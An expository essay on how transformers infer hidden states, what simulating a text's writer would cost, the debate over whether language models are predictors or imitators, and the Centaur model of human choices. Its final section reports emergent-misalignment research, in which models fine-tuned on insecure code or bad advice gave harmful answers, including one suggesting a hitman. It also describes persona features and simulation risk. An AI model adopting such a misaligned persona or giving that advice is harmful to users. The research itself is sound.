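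An observer starts by giving each state a probability of one third. After "AB", its belief is 0.36 for the first state, 0.59 for the second and 0.05 for the third. After "BA", the first two figures swap. Letter counts no longer determine the belief, because the order of the letters matters. There are 59,049 sequences of ten letters, and longer sequences can lead to new beliefs without limit.

This is the usual situation for hidden Markov processes, as Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) explain in *Divergent Predictive States*, building on a result by David Blackwell from the 1950s. One of their examples has only two hidden states, yet its possible beliefs form a Cantor set, the points left after removing the middle third of a line segment, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. The exceptions include processes in which the current state and the emitted symbol always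 determine the next state, so an observer who has identified the state never loses track of it.

Only exact prediction requires infinitely many beliefs, and many of them are almost identical. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016) proves that a predictor can be accurate on average using only the most recent symbols. But building a table of what follows each recent sequence can require a lot of data. For n hidden states and d symbols, the amount grows like d raised to a multiple of log n, while the process has only about n² + nd parameters.

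### What generating and predicting cost

Computational mechanics, a theory of structure in random processes, measures the memory needed to generate a process separately from the memory needed to predict it. Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, illustrate the difference with a mouse that has to generate an escape path and a fox that has to predict it.

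If each symbol in a string of 0s and 1s repeats the previous one 51% of the time, a predictor must remember the last symbol to give the exact probabilities for the next. Since 0 and 1 are equally common, this takes one full bit of memory, even though it raises the predictor's accuracy only from 50% to 51%.

A generator can use less memory by flipping a fair coin for 98% of the symbols and copying the previous symbol for the other 2%. Each symbol then matches the previous one with probability 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.51. If the choice to copy a symbol is made right after the symbol is emitted, the generator has to store the symbol only 2% of the time. Its average memory, measured as the entropy of its state, is then about 0.16 bits. A predictor can't do this because the past symbols don't show whether the next one will be a copy. Wolfgang Löhr devised this generator, and Ruebeck and colleagues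 found one that needs even less memory.

Depending on the source, either generating outputs or assigning probabilities to them can be the easier task to learn. In *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*, Naor recalls a 1994 result by Michael Kearns and others on a source that a program can feasibly learn to imitate but not to assign probabilities to. Naor then describes sources for which a program can feasibly learn only to assign probabilities.

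The order of generation can also matter, as in the example of a hash printed before its text. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) considers pseudorandom generators, programs that turn a short random seed into a long string that looks random. A program with the seed can produce the string easily, but a sampler that writes one token at a time and carries only a small private state between tokens can't reproduce the distribution of such strings.

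### A fractal in a small transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* whether a network trained only to predict the next symbol would represent these beliefs. They trained a four-layer transformer on ten-letter sequences from the version of Mess3 described above.

A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The update for each letter maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy inside it. After many letters, the possible beliefs form a fractal of copies within copies. The researchers could therefore calculate the exact shape to expect before they looked inside the network.

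The network represents each position in the text with 64 numbers. The researchers calculated the correct belief for every possible input and fitted a linear probe from the 64 numbers in the last layer to the three probabilities. A plot of the probe's output showed the fractal.

A probe might find a pattern in almost any large set of numbers, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. It appeared when they fitted the probe to 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they randomly paired the beliefs with the wrong inputs, the probe placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

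In Mess3, however, the belief is almost the same as the forecast. The probability that the next letter is A equals 0.11 plus 0.66 times the probability of the first state, and the same formula relates the other two letters to the other two states. Any network that forecasts accurately must therefore contain the information in the belief, so the fractal alone can't show that the network represents more than its forecast of the next letter.

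A better test used a second process, which repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. Two of its belief states can give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for longer sequences, just as two different Othello boards can allow the same moves. For example, the second bit in a group is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the third depends on both.

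The process has 36 belief states, many with identical forecasts. Distances between these states inside the network matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between forecasts. No single layer contained this arrangement, so Shai and colleagues had to combine the activity of all the layers to find it. They didn't test whether altering this activity changed the predictions.

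### Adding up evidence in parallel

Applying the update formula to ten letters takes ten sequential steps, but these networks have fewer than ten layers. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how a single-layer transformer approximates the result on Mess3.

The attention step treats each letter as separate evidence. It starts from the belief an observer would have with no evidence, then adds the change that each earlier letter alone would justify. Older letters count for less because the source may have changed state since. If the source moves to each of the other states with probability x, the influence of a letter n steps back is proportional to (1 − 3x)^n. With x = 0.15, a letter five steps back has about 5% of the influence of the latest one. The network's attention weights closely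 followed this curve.

Adding the evidence separately is slightly inaccurate. Suppose x = 0.15 and each state emits its own letter 60% of the time. After "AAA", the sum gives the first state a probability of 0.83, while the exact update gives 0.79, because repeated evidence for the same state should have less and less effect. The small network after attention in the layer adjusts the sums to bring them close to the exact beliefs.

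The theory also predicted that a single attention component would fail when x is greater than 1/3. In that range, 1 − 3x is negative, so a letter's influence should switch between positive and negative at each step, but attention weights can't be negative. As expected, a transformer with one attention component represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted less well. Adding a second component fixed the problem, with one handling the positive contributions and the other the negative ones.

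How close these approximations get to exact inference depends on the network and its training. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) repeated the Mess3 experiment with 16 networks and ten times as much training. The networks' predictions kept improving, and so did the match between their activity and the exact beliefs. In a single run ten times longer still, the match later worsened and then began to level off. A finite transformer can't express the exact beliefs, so that network may have been settling on a nearby approximation. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) found a much coarser approximation in a different task. After attention, the networks represented only whether the evidence was positive, negative or balanced, although the exact belief had five possible values.

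### Sources with several independent parts

Exact inference takes much more memory when a source has many parts. Suppose a source consists of 20 independent processes, each with three hidden states. A program that runs them has to store 20 current states, one for each process. An observer that gave a probability to every combination would need about 3.5 billion numbers. If the evidence about each process can be kept separate, the observer needs only two numbers per process, or 40 in all.

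In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues tested whether a network learns one joint belief about a process with several parts or a separate belief about each part. They combined five processes, three of them versions of Mess3, and gave each combination of outputs its own token. Nothing in the 432 tokens indicated that the source had parts. A joint belief would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would vary in 10 altogether. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activity. Networks large enough to represent the joint belief also kept the parts separate.

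The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. This links the parts, because a token that is implausible for one part is probably noise and should count for less as evidence about the others. Separate beliefs ignore this link, which makes predictions less accurate. The networks still learned separate beliefs first, and largely kept them when there was little noise. With more noise, they gradually added dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy.

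Treating the parts as independent is therefore an exact shortcut for some sources and a heuristic for others. The networks' tendency to do this doesn't prove that they left out every connection in the noisy data, since the remaining 5% of the variation could contain some.

### Exact beliefs or recent symbols

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states and found that it predicted from a window of recent symbols. Its output weights almost exactly matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols.

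They also gave language models long sequences from hidden Markov processes without any further training. As the sequences got longer, the models' forecasts approached those of an observer that knew the process. A probe could read the correct belief from the activity of Qwen-3-1.7B, a small language model. When the source was noisy and changed slowly, replacing this activity in the first few layers had little effect on the forecasts, but replacing it in later layers did change them. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, a probe could read the belief, but the replacements failed completely.

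Dai and colleagues found that, of the methods they compared, weighted combinations of recent symbols had the most consistent influence on Qwen's forecasts. They conclude that language models approximate the best forecast this way instead of updating an exact belief one symbol at a time. This is consistent with the work on attention, since the attention step in Mess3 also adds up weighted contributions from recent symbols. Such a sum contains much of the information in the exact belief, so a probe can find the belief even if the network never computed it by the formula.

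The networks in these experiments infer what state the source is in, which the source itself never has to do. The choice between simulation and heuristics leaves out this kind of inference. The networks don't step through the source's hidden states, and their inference is partly a shortcut. A network could also predict such a process badly even though the process takes almost no computation to run, because working out its state from the outside takes much more.

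### How far this applies to ordinary text

Any source of text can be described as a hidden Markov process if the process is allowed infinitely many states, so describing language this way rules nothing out. The useful predictions come from small processes with known states. For realistic text, an exact belief would include a probability for every hidden state, which is far more numbers than a network has to represent it. Shai and colleagues accept that a language model would have to compress this belief, and they leave open what information the model would discard.

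*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) tests a case between toy processes and real language. The language model Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while software pushed its internal activity in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. At each token, the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the documents alone.

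An ideal observer with access to Gemma's probabilities could identify the current direction 76.2% of the time. A probe of the new transformer identified it 57.7% of the time and matched the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. But a control network, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the match therefore came from recognising how each direction affects the text, and only a little from knowing how the directions follow one another. Before the first change of direction, when that knowledge doesn't help, the two networks did equally well.

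In ordinary text nobody knows the true hidden states, which makes a model's beliefs about them much harder to find. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the larger model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged like a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. In five of 13 candidate groups, position within the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature did. Only one of the five, which seemed to distinguish first-person from third-person text, also had a positive result when Levinson changed the model's internal activity to steer its writing. Its steering score was 0.42, compared with 0.36 for a randomly assembled group, so this is weak evidence that the model uses the shape to keep track of who is speaking.

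## What it would cost to simulate the writer of a text

Networks trained on text seem to infer some facts about its source, such as whether somebody is writing in the first person. A far stronger claim is that a language model predicts the next word by simulating the person who chose it, thought by thought. In the dispute over *Simulators*, Oliver Habryka objected that simulating the world and its writers would take an enormous amount of computation. Researchers have estimated how much computation it would take to match or copy a brain, so we can roughly quantify his objection.

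### One second of a brain

A forward pass takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of active parameters and a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Many models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and only those count as active. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Attention to a long text adds to this, but rarely enough to affect a comparison between numbers that differ by a factor of thousands.

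In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and used several methods to estimate the answer. One method adds up the computation that the brain's cells and connections appear to do. Another starts from artificial systems that already imitate a small part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales up. A third uses the brain's energy consumption to calculate an upper limit on its computation. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He considered 10^13 to 10^17 a plausible range, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10%.

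A steady typist produces about one token a second, or roughly 45 words a minute. By Carlsmith's central estimate, that second of brain activity takes as much computation as 5,000 forward passes. The low and high ends of his range give 50 and 500,000 passes.

Carlsmith was estimating the computation needed to match the brain's performance, and he points out that the most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's way. Simulating a particular writer may require far more detail, since the program has to arrive at that writer's words by going through that writer's mental steps. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the possible levels of detail in a 2008 roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The last column below divides their figures by the 2 × 10^11 FLOP of one forward pass.

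| What the program keeps track of | FLOP per second | Equivalent in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 5 × 10^3 |
| Each neuron's electrical pulses | 10^18 | 5 × 10^6 |
| Voltages and currents along each neuron's branches | 10^22 | 5 × 10^10 |
| Concentrations of small molecules in each part of a neuron | 10^25 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Where protein complexes are and what state they are in | 10^30 | 5 × 10^18 |
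| Single molecules | 10^43 | 5 × 10^31 |

Each figure is a simple product. For the small molecules, it is 10^18 concentrations times 1,000 FLOP to update each one times 10,000 updates a second. The estimates are very rough. The entries for electrical pulses multiply to 10^19, ten times the total printed in the roadmap.

Later work hasn't narrowed the range much. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) cites the roadmap's range of 10^15 to 10^30 and says that nobody yet knows which biological details matter. It estimates that a computing cluster of the size used to train leading AI systems could run a human brain with either of two simplified kinds of model. One research group had already used 14,000 graphics processors for a human-scale model. But the simplified models leave out lasting changes in the connections between neurons, so a writer simulated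 this way couldn't form new memories.

Even with unlimited computing power, simulating a writer would still require finding out what to compute. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides this problem into building working models of the brain's parts and scanning a particular brain to find how its parts connect. Zanichelli and colleagues report complete wiring diagrams for adult fruit flies, which have about 140,000 neurons, but none for a human being. A language model is trained only on text, without a scan of the writer's brain.

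Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the gap with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it would probably produce a plausible but made-up answer, whereas a copy of the brain could retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine its writer's brain. They call the diary model a "simulation" and the copied brain an "emulation", but Habryka's "simulation" is closer to their "emulation".

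### Memory, depth and the writer's day

A forward pass also has too little memory to simulate a writer's neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a model of one brain's neurons and their pulses takes 8,000 terabytes to store. A language model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 0.2 terabytes, or 1/40,000 as much, and it has to use the same parameters for every writer on the internet.

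Serial depth is another obstacle. The neuron model in the roadmap takes 1,000 time steps to simulate each second of brain activity, and each step depends on the one before. GPT-3 runs through 96 layers in order to predict each token. A layer might cover several steps if there were a shortcut, but nobody knows of a general shortcut for a network of neurons.

The estimate so far covers only the second the writer spends typing the word. If an article of 750 words, or about 1,000 tokens, took three hours to plan and write, simulating the writer's brain for that time at 10^15 FLOP per second would take about 10^19 FLOP. Predicting every token of the article would take 2 × 10^14 FLOP, about 50,000 times less. For a scientific paper of 10,000 tokens that took one researcher a year of 2,000 working hours, simulation would take about 3.6 million times as much compute as prediction.

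The simulation must also include the writer's surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that an environment that would convince all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP per second, which is less than Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. But many texts depend on facts that a merely convincing environment wouldn't get right, as a match report depends on who scored. Simulating the match to find out would take about 10^20 FLOP for the brains of the 22 players over 90 minutes, plus more for their bodies, the ball and the referee.

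At 10^15 FLOP per brain per second, simulating all 8 billion people alive would take 8 × 10^24 FLOP for each second of the world's history, as much computation as 40 trillion forward passes. This estimate covers only people's brains, not the weather, animals or machines, and its level of detail may be much too low.

### What these numbers rule out

No forward pass contains a neuron-by-neuron simulation of the writer, let alone of the Earth. This conclusion is secure for the more detailed levels of simulation, which would require at least millions of times more computation than a forward pass performs. It is weaker at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, 10^13 FLOP, because a model with a trillion active parameters would fall short by a factor of only five. In that case, the limits on memory and depth are better evidence than the amount of arithmetic.

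The numbers are also consistent with a coarse simulation. A network might represent a writer with a few dozen quantities, such as mood, purpose and what the writer has just noticed, and update them over a few steps. This would take very little computation. Experiments on the internal activity of language models could test whether they do this.

A model that can't simulate people may still predict them well. Learned weather models beat numerical ones on most average measures with perhaps a ten-thousandth of the computation. On the unpublished physics problems described earlier, which take an expert about a day or less, GPT-6 Astra wrote roughly 18,000 tokens per problem. Assuming it used 100 billion active parameters, each problem took 3.6 × 10^15 FLOP. By Carlsmith's central estimate, an expert's brain does that much computation in less than four seconds, so the model found the answers without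 anything like a simulation of the expert finding them.

### When the answer comes first

Simulating the writer would sometimes not help, even with unlimited computation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, made the main argument for this before Habryka's review. He argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a predictor may need more ability than the writer whose next word it predicts.

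He imagines a web page that lists the product of two primes followed by the primes, such as "3,233, 53, 61". The writer chose 53 and 61 and multiplied them. A predictor reading from the left has to factor 3,233 to predict the numbers that follow. If the page listed the primes first, the predictor would only have to multiply them. For primes of 300 digits, the school method of multiplication takes 90,000 single-digit multiplications, while no published method can recover the primes from their product in any practical time.

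A cryptographic hash followed by its text, the example that Habryka later used, has the same structure. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* explains why training would remove a simulation of the writer in this case, even if a network had one. The simulation would internally choose a plausible sentence and compute its hash, then write the hash followed by the sentence. This would work very well for generating pages, because the hash would match the sentence.

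A network that predicts the hash of its own private sentence is very bad at predicting somebody else's page. Suppose that each character of the hash has 16 possible values and that the network gives 99.9% to the character from its own sentence. On a real page that character is right only one time in 16, so the network's average log-loss is about 9.0 per character, compared with 2.8 for a network that gives every value the same probability. Training therefore favours the second network, although in a rollout it will write a random hash followed by an unrelated sentence.

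Simulating the writer can still be useful as part of a search. If the hidden text is one of a thousand common passwords, a predictor could hash each one and see which result matches the hash in the text. Each trial repeats what the writer did once, and the predictor may need up to a thousand trials. If the hidden text is an ordinary sentence, there are far too many candidates to try.

Yudkowsky thinks that much ordinary text has a milder version of this problem. News reports describe events that nobody could have foreseen, and the results section of a paper reports what researchers observed. People also spend hours polishing text, while the network has to predict each token in about as many sequential steps as it has layers. When writers make mistakes, a good predictor has to predict which ones, even if it would not make them itself. In his most extreme example, someone effortlessly invents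 a string of nonsense words that ends in "mongo". A mind that gave that last word a probability of 20% after reading the others, and perhaps the speaker's whole history on social media, would need extraordinary insight.

He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if these models thought as humans do. This extends the earlier point about belief states, that an observer has to infer things about the source that the source doesn't need to infer about itself.

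### How much a hard task tells us

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that GPT is a predictor and that it probably doesn't work by picking a person and then simulating that person. But he doubted that one can infer much from the difficulty of the task. He proposed a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, encrypted with a strong cipher. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher, which makes the game harder in one sense than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that ignores the encrypted move and wins a third of its games is unremarkable.

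Christiano also asked whether some of a model's ability comes from copying useful steps of human thought, which can't be determined from the training loss. A model could be asked directly how a news story will end, or asked to write out a person's step-by-step reasoning about the ending. If the second gives better answers, the model is benefiting from those steps, which lead it to correct conclusions for the same reason they lead people to them. He expected this to fade for an extremely powerful predictor, but to matter for a long time before that. His distinction fits the evidence on arithmetic, where a model adds by rotation inside a forward pass and can also write out the method taught in school.

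Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, accepted that predicting human text doesn't limit a model to human ability but thought that parts of the argument were wrong. Brains also try to predict their sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Humans and GPT differ in their data, design and limits, but both have limited resources and have to use them where they reduce error most. By this reasoning, a mind with any realistic limits would put little effort into "mongo". Kulveit noted that some people try to predict lottery numbers, and that we learn very little about how they think from their failure.

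He divides human mistakes into systematic and random ones. Often the simplest way to predict a systematic mistake is to imitate the process that causes it. For example, a predictor can get the answer of a pupil who always forgets to carry by doing the sum without carrying. No realistic predictor can predict random mistakes. So Yudkowsky's actress might work by imitation after all, at least for the mistakes she can predict.

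In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky said he had meant only that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. He was arguing against the belief that a model trained to imitate human text can't become more capable than the humans who wrote it. Kulveit agreed that this belief is false but still called the comparison of difficulty a type error. Neither people nor GPT-4 could match the other's performance at the other's task.

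Kulveit has the stronger argument about how models think. The hash example proves that a predictor can't always succeed by simulating the writer, which refutes the idea of a human ceiling. But most training text is ordinary, and imitating a writer's reasoning may be the most efficient way to lower the loss on it, so the example doesn't show that a network will use unhuman methods there. Another commenter suggested a useful rule: one can often predict something without simulating it, but the more information the prediction has to contain about its subject, the more the predictor has to contain something equivalent to a simulation.

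Oh and Linzen (2026) report that language models predict upcoming words far more accurately than people do. They attribute this to more training data, better long-term memory for that data, and better short-term memory for the text so far. None of these requires deeper insight into the writer. The superhuman accuracy is a fault in a model of how people read.

A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* remarked that by 2024 the question no longer mattered in practice, because developers also trained their models on synthetic data and human feedback. That is a fair point about chatbots, but developers still train some models purely to predict what people do, and one of them allows a direct test.

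### A model fitted to ten million choices

Centaur is a language model that predicts how people behave in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), collected data from 160 experiments, with 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices, and rewrote it as text. In a typical experiment, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and sees how many points each choice wins. The researchers then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 70 billion parameters, by adding new parameters equal to 0.15% of the original number. They scored only the tokens that stood for human choices, so the fine-tuning did not train the model to write the instructions.

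They held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average log-loss on these people's choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the tasks. This means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, while the specialised models gave it about 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared.

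Centaur also did well on tasks that differed from its training data. One experiment used a story about magic carpets, where the training data had only a version with spaceships. Centaur's loss was 0.51, against 0.61 for the specialised model. Another experiment used three slot machines, while the training data included tasks with two machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three. There Centaur's loss was 0.42, against 0.98 for the specialised model. On questions of logical reasoning, which the researchers had kept out of the training data, the extra training reduced the loss from 1.92 to 1.65. The first two tests look like the new combinations on which video models also did well, since the training data included tasks close to them. The logic test is further from that data, although Llama had presumably already been trained on a great deal of text about logic.

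These scores come from predicting one choice at a time, given a real person's earlier choices. Binz and colleagues also ran rollouts. In a slot-machine task, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average, against 52.8 for people, and it explored uncertain options about as much as they did. In a task that distinguishes planning ahead from repeating whatever was rewarded last time, some rollouts showed planning, some showed repetition and some showed a mix, as different people's choices do. The rollouts are better evidence than single predictions, because they could have drifted into behaviour that no participant showed. The range of strategies also suggests that Centaur reproduces the variety of a population instead of an average person.

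### Remembering too many digits

*Centaur: A model without a theory* accepts that Centaur predicts well and that the collection of experiments is valuable. But it objects that nobody had put the model through severe tests, that the model lacks the most basic limits of human thought, and that successful prediction isn't an explanation. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his co-workers tested the second objection with simple experiments, and the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from a person's.

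Most people can repeat back a list of about seven digits. In a *Science* news report, O'Grady (2025) writes that critics complain that Centaur can recall too many digits and reacts at superhuman speed.

The first result is unsurprising given how a transformer works. All the digits are still in the text when the model has to repeat them, and attention can copy them one by one, whereas a person has to hold the list in memory while new digits arrive. Centaur's training data included experiments on digit span, but experimenters have little reason to give people lists far too long for anyone to remember. The training therefore did little to teach the network what a person would do with such a list, and outside the usual range it probably did what its architecture makes easy.

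Later research, described in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, suggests that Centaur was just very good at memorising patterns. A predictor could do well on many of these tasks without following the instructions. For example, it could predict that someone who has pressed the same button nine times in a row will probably press it again, whatever the game is.

The critics' tests are good evidence that Centaur doesn't reach its predictions the way people reach their choices. They don't invalidate the results on held-out participants, which measure how well Centaur predicts choices. A psychologist could reasonably use Centaur to estimate what people will probably do in a new version of a familiar task, but not to learn what happens to human memory under unusual strain, because Centaur's responses would reflect how transformers work.

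Binz and colleagues found that the extra training made the model's internal activity correspond more closely to human brain activity. Like a successful probe, this result shows only that the network contains related information, and such a network could still have no limit on memory.

### Asking for papers from the future

If a model predicts text by working out where the text came from, users might get text from it that nobody has written yet. Tom Shlomi gave a small example in a reply to Yudkowsky's post. A model trained on chess games would learn human chess. But if the records list the winner before the moves, a good enough predictor could play better than any human when given a prompt that lists White as the winner. Another commenter replied that this would still be pattern matching on human games, and that programs built to win at chess don't have that limitation.

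*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and others, considers the same idea on a large scale. A user gives a powerful predictor the opening of a research paper from some years in the future that solves an important problem in AI safety, and the predictor writes the rest.

The authors mainly worry that the predictor might attribute the requested paper to a superintelligent AI with harmful aims, and continue the text as that AI would. They call this simulation risk. The risk grows when the request is for a more impressive paper, because people are less likely to have written it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor assigns a 5% probability to such an AI already existing. It gives human researchers a 30% chance of producing a modest result, and the AI a 50% chance. The probability that the AI wrote the modest paper is then 0.025/(0.025 + 0.285), or 8%. If people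 had only a 1% chance of producing the result, the same calculation would give 72%. The authors still think the method can do much better than just hoping for a good outcome, as long as the predictor assigns a low probability to a harmful superintelligence existing now.

This assumes that the predictor treats a paper's heading as evidence about who wrote it and when. Nothing in the training data requires that for future dates. Every training document dated after the end of training was a story, a forecast, a joke or a misprint, so a model that had learned only what usually follows such a date would write more fiction. To write a real paper from the future, it would have to extend its knowledge of how research develops into a period its training data doesn't cover, much like a weather model used to predict storms stronger than any in its records.

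A network needs little compute to represent some facts about a text's origin. It can infer that the author is an expert, that the year is late and that the tone is formal, and those inferences would change the style of its writing and perhaps how careful it is. Simulating the research behind a discovery would take far more compute. If 20 researchers worked on the problem for five years, simulating their brains would take about 7 × 10^23 FLOP at Carlsmith's central estimate, while writing a paper of 10,000 tokens takes the model 2 × 10^15. The model would have to reach their result with far less computation than simulating them requires.

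The order of the text makes this harder, because a paper's abstract gives the result before the argument for it. The model has to commit to an answer first, as it does with the hash and the primes. It could instead reason through the problem at length in writing and then write the abstract. But then the result comes mostly from that reasoning, which the user could have asked for without pretending that the year was 2040.

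The danger depends on the same abilities as the benefit, though not to the same degree. Guessing that an AI wrote the paper takes little computation, and so does imitating the way a hostile AI talks in fiction. Writing a flawed safety proposal that would fool experts takes nearly as much skill as writing a sound one. A model that can't work out a sound proposal is therefore unlikely to produce the most dangerous kind of flawed one, but it might still write something crude and harmful because it has guessed the wrong author.

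## How training on insecure code spreads to other behaviour

Suppose developers fine-tune a chatbot on programs with security holes. If the network holds only separate rules for separate kinds of text, the training should change how it writes code but not its advice about marriage. If the network also predicts text by inferring what sort of writer would produce it, the training could change its answers on any subject. Researchers released the results of almost exactly this experiment in February 2025.

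### Six thousand insecure programs

The published version is Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security hole but no comments or explanation. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone permission to alter the copy. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

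The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another language model scored each answer for harm. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave harmful answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. One reply suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

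Control experiments narrowed down the cause. Neither GPT-4o trained on secure code nor models trained to stop refusing harmful requests showed the effect. The models trained not to refuse complied when a user asked for something harmful, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests but gave harmful answers to innocent questions.

In the third control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. The broad misalignment didn't appear. This result is the most informative because both datasets train the network to write the same programs, so a rule that concerned only code would have changed in much the same way with either one. The difference lies in what the code implies about whoever supplies it. A helpful teacher or a saboteur could write insecure code on request, but only the saboteur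 would slip it to a user who hadn't asked for it. Betley and colleagues concluded that the assistant's perceived intent probably matters, not just the content of its answers.

### Bad advice and lost safety training

Other researchers soon found the effect with other data. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in models from three families, including a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. Its training sets contained bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% in earlier work, so confused output can't account for the harmful answers. Experts surveyed before the original result came out did not expect it.

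Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to eight kinds of incorrect advice, from car maintenance to law, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). All eight produced broad misalignment, and subtly wrong advice produced slightly more than absurd advice. They also got the effect by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and training favours those that score well. A score carries far less information than a written answer to copy, so they suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the network already represents it.

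*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training and lets old behaviour return. But training on secure code should also cause some erosion, and it didn't have the same effect. Wang and colleagues found just as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Betley and colleagues even found it in a base model, which had no post-training to erode. That model answered every question with code, so they had to embed the questions in a web program. This made it harder to tell insecure code from a harmful answer. For example, the model wrote a script that displayed the message "join my cult".

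Erosion may still contribute. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on chemistry answers that people had posted on a question-and-answer site. The answers with the most downvotes caused more misalignment than those with the most upvotes, but both caused some. The idea that a model infers a bad character from its training data doesn't easily explain why the most upvoted answers had this effect.

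### Features for villains and sarcasm

Wang and colleagues analysed GPT-4o's activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity down into features like those in the study of Claude's addition. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's original training, before any fine-tuning on bad advice. Then they compared GPT-4o before and after that fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity rose most.

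The researchers then steered the model by adding a multiple of each feature's direction to the network's activity as it generated text. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of the output was incoherent, and kept the ten features that affected misalignment most. Adding these directions made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better.

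The strongest of the ten features, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters in the original training text. It also responded to prompts that try to get round a chatbot's rules by asking the chatbot to play a character. Several other features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. The researchers propose that GPT-4o had learned to represent such characters because they occur in ordinary text. Making one of them more active lowers the training loss by making bad advice about cars more likely. It also makes bad advice about money more likely, because the same character gives both.

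The features had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and they also showed more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction. A single switch between good and evil could not account for these differences.

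A little further training seemed to reverse the misalignment. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1%. The same number of training steps on correct health advice, a different subject, reduced it to 0.5%. The insecure code therefore probably hadn't changed thousands of separate rules, because a few answers about health shouldn't have repaired them.

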